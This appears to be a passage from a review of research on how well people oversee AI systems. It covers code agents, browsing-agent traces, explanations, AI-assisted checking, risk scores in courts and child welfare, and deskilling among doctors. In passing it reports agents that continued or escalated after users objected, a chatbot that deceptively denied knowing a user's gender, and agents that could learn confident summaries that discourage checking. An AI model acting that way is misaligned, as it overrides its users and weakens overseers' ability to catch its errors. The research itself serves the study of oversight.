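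Participants had little sense of which defects they had missed. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Longer checking may have helped, but part of the difference must be time spent repairing the code.

After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had done. In the next three tasks, participants fixed 51% of the hidden defects, up from 28%. They still did some extra checking in about 92% of tasks, but they recognised the defect in 54%, up from 31%. Practice may explain some of the improvement. One participant said that learning about a failure had suggested there might be a trap in the questions. A programmer at work would seldom have that reason to be suspicious.

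A visible failure may also sharpen people's attention, but perhaps only briefly. When a hidden-defect task immediately followed a task in which the code had failed its checks, participants fixed 12 of 24 defects. When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Similarly, the students who lost faith in an adviser after two errors in a row regained it after one right answer. But only six people contributed to the second figure, and the tasks varied widely in difficulty, with fix rates from 8% to 75%. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

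More skilled programmers fixed more of the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. Everyone had to use the agent, so the experiment has no unaided baseline, and some participants might have made the same mistakes when writing the code themselves.

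Once the participants recognised a defect, they could correct the code in their own time. With the less autonomous agents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, however, intervention most often failed because the agent continued or escalated after the user objected.

### Better displays and misplaced confidence

A clearer record of an agent's steps might help people who struggle to find the faulty one. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and displays a trace, or record, of its plans, actions and screenshots.

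In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none worked out the right answer. The trace contained the information, but participants found it long and repetitive.

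The second study compared three shorter displays. Participants gave the right verdict on 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary that linked to the evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so the ranking is tentative. Participants' explanations are more informative than the ranking. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart mostly shows the agent's plan, and a sensible plan is little evidence that the agent carried out each step correctly.

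For the third study, the researchers combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full trace. A green tick marked each requirement the agent had recorded as met, and a click opened the relevant screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half with this display and half with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong.

Participants' verdicts were correct 35 out of 48 times (73%) with the old display and 37 out of 48 times (77%) with the new one. The reported averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The whole gain came from right answers, of which they rejected two with the old display and none with the new one. They caught errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271, but with so few participants this difference could be chance.

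The new display changed how confident people were when they were wrong. The table shows their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 7, when they accepted an answer.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| The answer was right | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| The answer was wrong | 3.64 | 4.82 |

With the ordinary display, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than people who accepted a right one, so a manager could have used their doubt to decide which answers to check again. This difference disappeared with the new display. The rise in confidence about wrong answers is based on 11 verdicts per display, and its 95% interval barely excludes zero, so the experiment needs repeating with more people. The rise in confidence across all answers is even less certain.

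Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks were responsible. They filled in the list by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met also got a tick. A real system that generated such a list from its own trace could repeat its errors in the same way. Other experiments have tested a different remedy, giving checkers a separate AI to help them.

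### Newer models and longer tasks

These experiments used GPT-4o, Step 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5, all of which newer models have overtaken. This hardly matters where researchers chose the wrong answers themselves, because the result depends on how people respond to a given error, and a newer model could state the same error just as fluently. But the errors that models make on their own do change. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the film questions, all three failed the hardest one but were often right on the others.

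A better model makes fewer errors, but the ones that remain may be harder to see. Suppose a system's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, but the errors become subtler and the share that the overseer catches drops from 55% to 29%. These are the rates at which the video experts caught the largest and smallest planted errors. Uncaught errors would still fall from 4.5 to 1.4 per 100 decisions, so the results would be safer even though the overseer contributed less.

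The short programming tasks are a more serious limit. They took minutes and involved a single function, and everyone knew that a researcher was watching. An agent that changes a large program can introduce defects in far more places, and a reviewer has to choose among many more possible tests. But developers who know their own code and have to deal with its faults may choose better tests than volunteers who have just read a task description. Dissanayake and colleagues recommend studying naturally occurring failures in larger collections of code, with current agents.

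## Experiments on aids for catching errors

Most of the programmers who missed a hidden defect had never produced any evidence of it. An aid could supply that evidence or make people think harder before they accept an answer. Overall accuracy is a poor test of such aids because, if a system is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will raise their accuracy, even if they catch fewer of its mistakes. Researchers therefore have to look separately at the cases the system gets wrong.

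### Explanations

If a system gives its reasons, people might notice when the reasons are bad. But in an early test, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people accept more of an AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong, according to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026).

Mishra and colleagues then ran their own experiment with a newer model. They asked 240 people whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. Everyone saw photographs, technical details and a verdict from GPT-5.1, which was right 75% of the time. Some people also saw a short written explanation. Some saw two extra verdicts from the model, one based only on the photographs and one based only on the technical details.

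| Aid | Followed right advice, without and with the aid | Rejected wrong advice, without and with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | 69.9%, 74.6% | 40.0%, 37.7% |
| Two extra verdicts | 69.8%, 74.7% | 41.9%, 35.8% |

Explanations raised overall accuracy by about three percentage points, but only by improving decisions in cases where the advice was right. They had no detectable effect on how often people rejected wrong advice. The extra verdicts made people reject wrong advice less often. People took agreement between the two verdicts as a sign that the model was right, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not indicate whether it was. Agreement may be more informative in a real system. Seeing the verdicts disagree did not change people's decisions, although it could have given them a reason to be suspicious.

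Even people who had both aids were right only 66.9% of the time, so they would have done better to accept every verdict the model gave. At the rates in the table, people using explanations to decide when to override the model would reduce errors only if the model were wrong in more than about 40% of cases.

The effect also depends on the reader and the task. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people without experience of AI were the most easily misled by text explanations. When a wrong suggestion with a text explanation contradicted their first choice, they switched to it 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people who had used AI. In one of the three studies in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. In another, people with explanations had the highest rates of both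 accepting correct predictions and overriding wrong ones.

Differences in the effort of checking may account for much of this variation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Suppose a model rates a car's price as fair and gives the low mileage as the reason. A buyer who does not know what such cars cost is no better able to judge the price. If the model links to three similar cars on sale nearby, the buyer can compare prices in a minute.

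*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, found that people did not rely more on wrong advice when the AI explained it with extracts from the evidence than when it gave no explanation. Earlier studies had found that summaries in the AI's own words could mislead people. In an experiment described in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), explanations raised trust in both right and wrong answers, while clickable sources made people less likely to accept wrong ones. Evidence can still mislead people if the system selects only the parts that support its answer.

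### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing can mean any step that interrupts quick acceptance of the AI's advice, such as a delay or having people answer first. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that such steps reduced reliance on wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) recounts that the most effective versions were also the ones people tended to find frustrating or cumbersome.

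Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were at risk of becoming violent. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. In the heart-sound experiment, answering first did not help physicians resist a failing program either.

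A forcing step gives people time to think but no new evidence about the case. It can help people who missed an error because they didn't look carefully, as in the flight simulators, but it is less useful when they still can't tell after a careful look. If people rely less on wrong advice, they may also have become more suspicious of all advice rather than better at detecting errors.

### Arguments for both answers

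In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues also let people test an answer by questioning the model or by reading the case against the answer. They used two-option questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, because few participants would know the answers. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right. Its direct answers were right on 75% of the questions.

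In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions alone, discussed them with the model and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%. They ended up right on 72 of the 192 questions that the model got wrong, or 37.5%, which is worse than guessing. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that this method would fail against a model that was consistently wrong or that deceived people competently.

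Half of the participants first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. The planned tests showed no overall benefit from this. In an exploratory analysis, however, this group did better on the questions that the model had got wrong, and the researchers found no matching loss on the others, which is the pattern an overseer would want.

Reading both arguments resembles debate, a proposed method in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers before a judge. In earlier experiments, judges did better with debate than with a single AI adviser, but that adviser argued for the wrong answer half of the time, so trusting it was a poor strategy. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which such a method did better than an adviser that argues for the answer it would choose itself.

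### Online research that makes people surer

The second experiment gave people much more time and an independent source of evidence. 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online.

Doing the research made people more confident in the model's answer when it was right and, to a lesser extent, when it was wrong. The same happened among the 39 people who could earn $15 for every right answer. People's final accuracy was 73% to 74%, about the same as the model's. Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people who had seen one.

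The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements. For example, a model may state a rule of contract law correctly and then misapply it. Someone who looks up the rule and confirms it may become surer of the whole answer, although the mistake is in how the model applied the rule. Another explanation, which the experiment cannot rule out, is that questions that mislead a model may also have misleading evidence online.

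Half of the freelancers also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The lists did not improve their accuracy. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to help a non-expert.

*Confirmation bias* also casts doubt on an encouraging earlier result. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that many people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise copied the model's. The correlation doesn't prove this, since people may also talk longer about harder questions.

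This strategy can work well without any skill at judging the model. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 out of 100 questions and accepts the model's answers to the rest, and the model gets 75% right in both groups. The person scores 30 on the first group and 52.5 on the second, for a total of 82.5%, compared with 75% for the model alone. If a better model gets all 30 right, the person adds nothing, because the strategy provides no way to find errors on questions the person can't answer.

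### Letting an AI do part of the checking

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI can help people make the kind of judgements that overseeing AI requires. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. Some items asked whether a chatbot's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, and others tested facts or reasoning. Three people judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

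Without assistance, the human answer was right on 62.5% of items. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two main models in the study, was right on 65.3%. These similar scores came from partly different items:

| Share of all items | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The human answer would correct the model's error on 12.7% of items, which Shi and colleagues call the opportunity, and would replace a right answer with a wrong one on 15.5%, which they call the risk. Someone who always knew whether to trust the people or the model would be wrong only when both were wrong. That would give an accuracy of 78.0% (the model's 65.3% plus the 12.7% opportunity).

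People were right on only 36.7% of the items the model got wrong, because items that are hard for the model tend to be hard for people too. If people and the model erred independently, people would be right on 62.5% of those items, and the opportunity would grow to 21.7% of all items. People still complemented Sonnet better than a second model did. On the items held back for testing, an ideal chooser would reach 79.1% accuracy with Sonnet and people, but 74.9% with Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

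The researchers tried two forms of assistance. In one, people saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The table compares people's results with each form of assistance to their results without any. The figures for items the model got right are calculated from the changes that Shi and colleagues report.

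| | Sonnet's candidate answers | Gemini's smaller questions |
|---|---|---|
| People right when the model was wrong, unaided | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| People right when the model was wrong, with assistance | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| People right when the model was right, unaided | 76% | 78% |
| People right when the model was right, with assistance | 84% | 89% |
| Overall accuracy, unaided | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Overall accuracy, with assistance | 61.7% | 64.5% |

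The assistance barely changed overall accuracy, but people corrected far fewer of the model's errors with it. With Sonnet's candidate answers, the opportunity fell from 12.7% of items to about 7%, so even an ideal chooser could have corrected fewer errors than without the assistance. People also did worse on judgements plainly related to safety. Without assistance, they gave the right answer on 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans for a household robot, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% with the two forms of assistance.

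Offering alternatives did not solve the problem, because people seldom chose the right one. On one set of questions about deception, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people who saw the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time. In one conversation from that set, a chatbot presumed in an answer that the user was male, then denied having any information about the user's gender. All three unaided people recognised the denial as deceptive. Sonnet's list included that interpretation, but two of the three people who saw the list chose "not deceptive".

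Gemini's smaller questions were meant to leave the uncertain parts to people. But on questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts itself, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

These comparisons are observational, since the researchers ran the conditions as separate online studies and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. All the unaided judgements on the robot tasks came from only 11 people. On two datasets, the assistants had no web search but the models used for scoring did, so the advice people saw sometimes differed from the answer scored as the model's. Some of the official answers are also debatable, so people who appeared to correct the model on those items may have been wrong. The size of the loss is therefore uncertain, although it was similar for both forms of assistance and agrees with the randomised results on used cars.

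In an earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues showed people a model's two most likely answers, but only on items where the model had little confidence. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model's suggestions were right. It did not fall when they were wrong, but rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Unaided people had been right on only 28.4% of these items, so there were few correct answers that the assistance could have changed to wrong ones.

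### Whether confidence marks the errors

An organisation could collect separate answers from people and an AI model and use a rule to choose between them. Shi and colleagues tested three kinds of rule: choosing the more confident source, turning to people when the model's confidence fell below a threshold, and using both confidence scores to predict which source was right. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better source alone.

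Some pairings gained a little. With Sonnet and unaided people, one rule reached 68.0% on the test items, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone, but this was still well below the ideal chooser's 79.1%.

A rule for choosing between a person's answer and the model's improves accuracy only if it picks the person more often when only the person is right than when only the model is right. That requires a signal, such as confidence, that separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure how well confidence does this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means confidence separates them no better than chance, and 1 means it does so perfectly.

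The models' stated confidence indicated their errors somewhat better (0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini) than agreement among the three people indicated human errors (0.64). But agreement does not measure how confident each person felt, and it is a coarse signal because agreement among three people can take only a few values. The comparison therefore does not show that a model's confidence indicates its errors better than an individual's does.

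Better calibration would not be enough to help people catch errors. Confidence is well calibrated if answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. A model that was right on 65% of items and reported 65% confidence on every one would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help people tell which answers were wrong.

The most troublesome errors are those a model repeats with full confidence. Shi and colleagues sampled each model's answer five times and used the agreement between samples as one measure of confidence. On 39 unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times while people were right, and the rule for choosing between the two answers kept Sonnet's. With Gemini, one of the fitted rules always chose the model's answer, so it missed all 418 corrections that people could have made.

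Xu and colleagues had run into the same problem with GPT-5-mini, whose confidence levels were similar whether its answers were right or wrong. Their rules raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. A hospital or company that has people review only its system's low-confidence answers would catch some errors, but nobody would check for errors made with high confidence.

### Recommendations with quotes attached

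The strongest positive result comes from a task in which people could check each answer against a document. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant for courts that handle debt claims. If the person sued never responds, the court can rule for the company claiming the debt, but it must first check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. The files average about 55 pages, and lawyers at the Los Angeles court spend about four minutes on each case.

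The assistant recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each requirement, gives a reason, and cites quotes or tables from the file. The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review real cases with or without it. On average, students with the assistant were right on about 94% of requirements, compared with 88% for students without it and about 93% for the assistant alone. The difference between students with the assistant and the assistant alone was not statistically significant. Students with the assistant also took 25.9% less time than students without it.

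Students corrected most of the assistant's wrong recommendations. When the assistant was wrong, they tended to do slightly worse than unaided students, so they still relied on some wrong advice. The loss was small because the assistant was seldom wrong, and students gained more by adopting its correct recommendations on points that unaided students had misjudged.

Several features made the assistant's answers easy to check. Each requirement was a narrow question, such as whether the company had documented the date of the last payment. A student who saw the quoted date could confirm it by opening the page instead of searching the file. The software also discarded any quote it could not find in the original documents, which protected students from invented evidence. The benefit was largest where unaided students had to search through many pages. Assisted students made 47% fewer errors on the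 last payment date and 62% fewer on the balance owed. Accuracy hardly changed on whether the company had asked for more money than in its original complaint, which requires looking in only a few places.

Quotes are less helpful for catching what the assistant has overlooked. If the assistant cites a page that seems to confirm the debtor's address, the student may not notice another page that contradicts it. On the address requirement, assisted students rejected about 12 of the 19 defective cases, and unaided students about 13. Assisted students were still more accurate because they wrongly rejected fewer sound cases. On excessive claims, assisted students caught about 17 of 18 defects and unaided students 11. Both differences are uncertain because there were so few defects.

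The students were also new to this work and had up to ten minutes per case, so court staff might benefit more or less. Showing the quotes without the recommendations might reduce the remaining reliance on wrong advice, but Worledge and colleagues did not test this. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict.

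## How people override deployed systems

The law students who checked debt claims with an AI assistant knew that no court would act on their answers. Records of real decisions cover people whose choices had consequences. These people had often done the job for years, and they could consult a case file or listen to a caller as well as read the screen. The records can also span months or years of work with the same system.

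Researchers who study deployed systems usually don't know which decisions were right. When a judge jails a defendant before trial, for example, no one learns whether that person would have come back to court. Researchers therefore see outcomes only for cases decided one way, such as defendants who were released, and these cases are unrepresentative because people selected them.

### A fault in a child-welfare score

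A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers avoid part of this problem. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Starting in August 2016, a program showed them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. It used county records to estimate how likely each child was to be placed outside the home or to be the subject of another call, and displayed the highest score. If a child's placement score was 18 or more, the screen marked the investigation as "mandatory", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

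Some of the scores were wrong because database queries wrongly returned zeros for some facts about the family. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores from the correct records. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. The researchers then compared calls where workers had seen similar scores but the correct scores differed. Workers who relied only on the displayed scores would have investigated these calls equally often.

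| What the worker saw | Share of calls investigated |
|---|---|
| A score of 11 to 15 that was too low | almost 60% |
| A score of 11 to 15 that was correct or too high | about 30% |
| A "mandatory" label, right or wrong | 66% |
| A "mandatory" label that was wrong | 57% |

When the correct score made an investigation mandatory, workers investigated about equally often whatever score they saw, even one more than 12 points too low. The social workers who visited the families tended to agree with these decisions. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county accepted more than half of the families for services if the score had been too low, and 15% if it had not.

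Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, and showed no clear sign of discounting them except at the top of the scale. They declined 43% of the wrong "mandatory" labels, but also 34% of all "mandatory" labels. Some of the calls with wrong labels may have deserved an investigation anyway, so 43% is not strictly a hit rate.

Besides the score, the workers had the call itself and the county's database, which still held the correct facts. If the program counted a family's earlier contacts with child welfare as zero, a worker who opened the file would see those contacts. The workers had also learned to read such files before the county began using the program, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

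The workers corrected individual cases, apparently without knowing that the system was malfunctioning. The program showed them only a score, and the researchers suggest that they might have discovered the fault if they had seen the facts behind it. They may not even have recognised particular scores as wrong, because people who judged each call mainly on the file and the caller's account would produce much the same figures. But they did not ignore the program entirely. After it was introduced, the overall share of calls they investigated stayed at about 45%, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among calls whose correct score made an investigation mandatory.

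### Judges and managers who overrule working systems

The hotline workers were correcting a malfunction, whereas Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who overrule a program that works as intended. Their data cover 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The program recommends release or detention based on facts such as the defendant's age and criminal record. Under the law, judges should release most defendants while minimising misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests before trial. Judges overruled 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

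A strict judge can reduce misconduct just by jailing more people, so the researchers compared each judge with the program at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants and 18% of those commit misconduct. At the same rate, the program would have released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. If only 16% of that group would have committed misconduct, the judge's overrides made the results worse.

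Judges jailed some people whom the program would have released, so nobody knows how those people would have behaved if freed. To estimate this, the researchers used the court's shift system, which assigned judges to cases almost at random. Among defendants with scores in a given range, lenient judges released more than strict judges did. The researchers compared defendants' misconduct under strict and lenient judges, and from the trend could estimate what would have happened if everyone in that range had gone free. Without this step, the data would be consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the program.

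On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the program when they overruled it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had overruled it at random.

These better judges were hard to recognise. They overruled the program about as often as the others, for similar kinds of defendants, and had similar years of experience, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The difference seems to lie in how they used information that the program lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been rearrested for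 a serious violent crime, they jailed more low-risk defendants in other cases. But 10% of 62 judges is only about six people, so this description of a good overseer is tentative.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) found a similar pattern at 15 firms hiring for a simple service job. Half of the workers left within 99 days, so the firms wanted people who would stay. They introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, which summarizes an earlier version of the study, reports that the test lengthened the average stay by about 15%. Managers could still hire whomever they preferred, and the researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired.

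Even among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. At the firms that measured output, there was no sign that exceptions brought in more productive workers. This evidence is weaker than the bail evidence because managers were not assigned anything like randomly. The data also leave out job offers, so a manager whose green applicants had all turned the job down would wrongly appear to have overruled the test.

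### Overrides and the fear of blame

People also have reasons to follow a system that are unrelated to its accuracy. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reports that judges in Kentucky changed their bail decisions when they received explicit recommendations, even though the underlying predictions stayed the same. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommending lenient bail increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. These results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge may expect less blame if someone released on the program's recommendation reoffends.

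Elections seem to have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. An organisation therefore can't conclude from a low number of overrides that its overseers think the system is right.

In June 2017, a tool used by officers in the US immigration system stopped recommending release. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, although such recommendations had become much more common. Their supervisors became more likely to overrule decisions to release. This shows that people can keep following a tool after its recommendations have changed drastically. It is not clear evidence that they failed to detect a fault,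 because the officers may well have noticed the change and taken it for the agency's new policy.

### Why the results differ

The child-welfare and bail studies are consistent, because a person can decide worse than a sound system but better than a broken one, like the doctor in the murmur clinic before and after its program failed. De-Arteaga and colleagues measured workers mainly against the corrected score, so their study can't show whether the workers would have improved on a program without the fault. The bail study can't show how judges would have reacted to corrupted scores. A ban on overrides would probably have reduced misconduct in the bail court, but at the hotline decisions would have followed the wrong scores.

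The two groups also had different information. The hotline workers could see the facts that the faulty calculation had left out. The judges mostly relied on a written report, which listed the facts the program had used and some it had not, such as details of the charges and the defendant's address. They generally decided before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and seldom asked the defendant anything. The success of a few judges shows that the extra facts could help, but most judges could not tell which ones mattered.

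Limited feedback may be another reason. Judges can learn that someone they released has committed a new crime, but never learn that someone they jailed would have caused no trouble. This could make them stricter without making them more accurate. The managers in the hiring study were recruiters who probably did not supervise the people they hired, so they may not have heard who left early. None of these studies varied the feedback people received, so its effect here is a guess.

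### How developers check software agents

Software developers know more than most people about how AI agents fail, and they can run the code an agent produces. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Most had at least seven years' programming experience, and twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

Much of the developers' oversight took place before the agent started work. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, agreed a plan with it and split large jobs into small ones. They rarely watched it work, perhaps because the small jobs finished quickly. Most of their checking came afterwards, when they reviewed the code, and here they had adopted four shortcuts:

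- They treated the agent's plan as a true account of what it had done, and checked the plan instead of the code.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, or the agent's summary of it, for anything that looked odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

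Experiments suggest how these shortcuts could fail. People who accepted wrong answers from a web-browsing agent often said its process had looked reasonable. The required tests caught none of the hidden defects in the code that Dissanayake and colleagues gave programmers. One of the interviewed developers gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

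Developers checked code more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. But careful review was hard work because they had not written the code. One spent a long time trying to change something as small as a font size. Others felt they had to review everything again after each correction, in case the agent had altered something else.

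The interviews record what developers say they do, and nobody counted the errors they missed. Self-reports can be unreliable, as with the pilots who remembered warning signs that had never appeared. The interviews also date from July and August 2025, and these developers gave their agents fairly small tasks. Developers who skim would presumably miss more errors in longer tasks.

### Whether unaided skill declines

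People who stop doing a task themselves may become worse at checking it, as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators. The best-known evidence from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether doctors at four Polish centres still found as many adenomas when working without the AI.

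The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the centres introduced the AI in late 2021, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, when the AI was on or off depending on the date, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

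*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, as a rough substitute for the adenoma rate.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
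|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced (polyps) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced (polyps) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish result has several possible explanations besides a loss of skill. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Poland had suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed in ways that age and sex do not capture, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of them. The detection rate with AI was also below the earlier rate without it, although that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. A change in the patients could have lowered both rates. Detection rates fell most at the two centres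 where they were initially highest, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. Sánchez also suggests seasonal variation as a possible explanation.

Even if the doctors' behaviour did change, they may not have lost any skill, since three months is a short time to forget something practised for an average of 27 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors used to AI may become less motivated and less focused when it is off. In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may instead shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as making sure they have seen the whole bowel. They consider this shift harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the unaided skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. They recommend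 regular practice without AI and separate monitoring of results with and without it. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as a source of hypotheses and call for rigorous trials.

The timing of the measurements could also explain the difference between the countries. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may be temporary. But their own study could have missed a modest decline. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the study, which could have hidden a decline. Another study, the subject of the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also found that detection without AI did not decline over three years, but Pedersen and colleagues point out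 that ordinary learning over such a long period makes its results hard to interpret.

None of this research measured how often doctors found growths that the AI had missed, which is what an overseer has to do. How often doctors find growths without AI is only an indirect measure of that ability.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, published in August 2026, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the skills people need to do it. When an agent does most of the work, its user has fewer chances to look for evidence and practise the task. Frequent requests for permission also tire people, who then approve actions with less thought. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop in which developers train agents on users' approval, tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, and the agents learn to write confident, simplified summaries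 that discourage checking.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must monitor as they happen. Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that such tools can help, but argue that using them takes the same attention and judgement that are under strain, and that no display can prevent fatigue over a long session.

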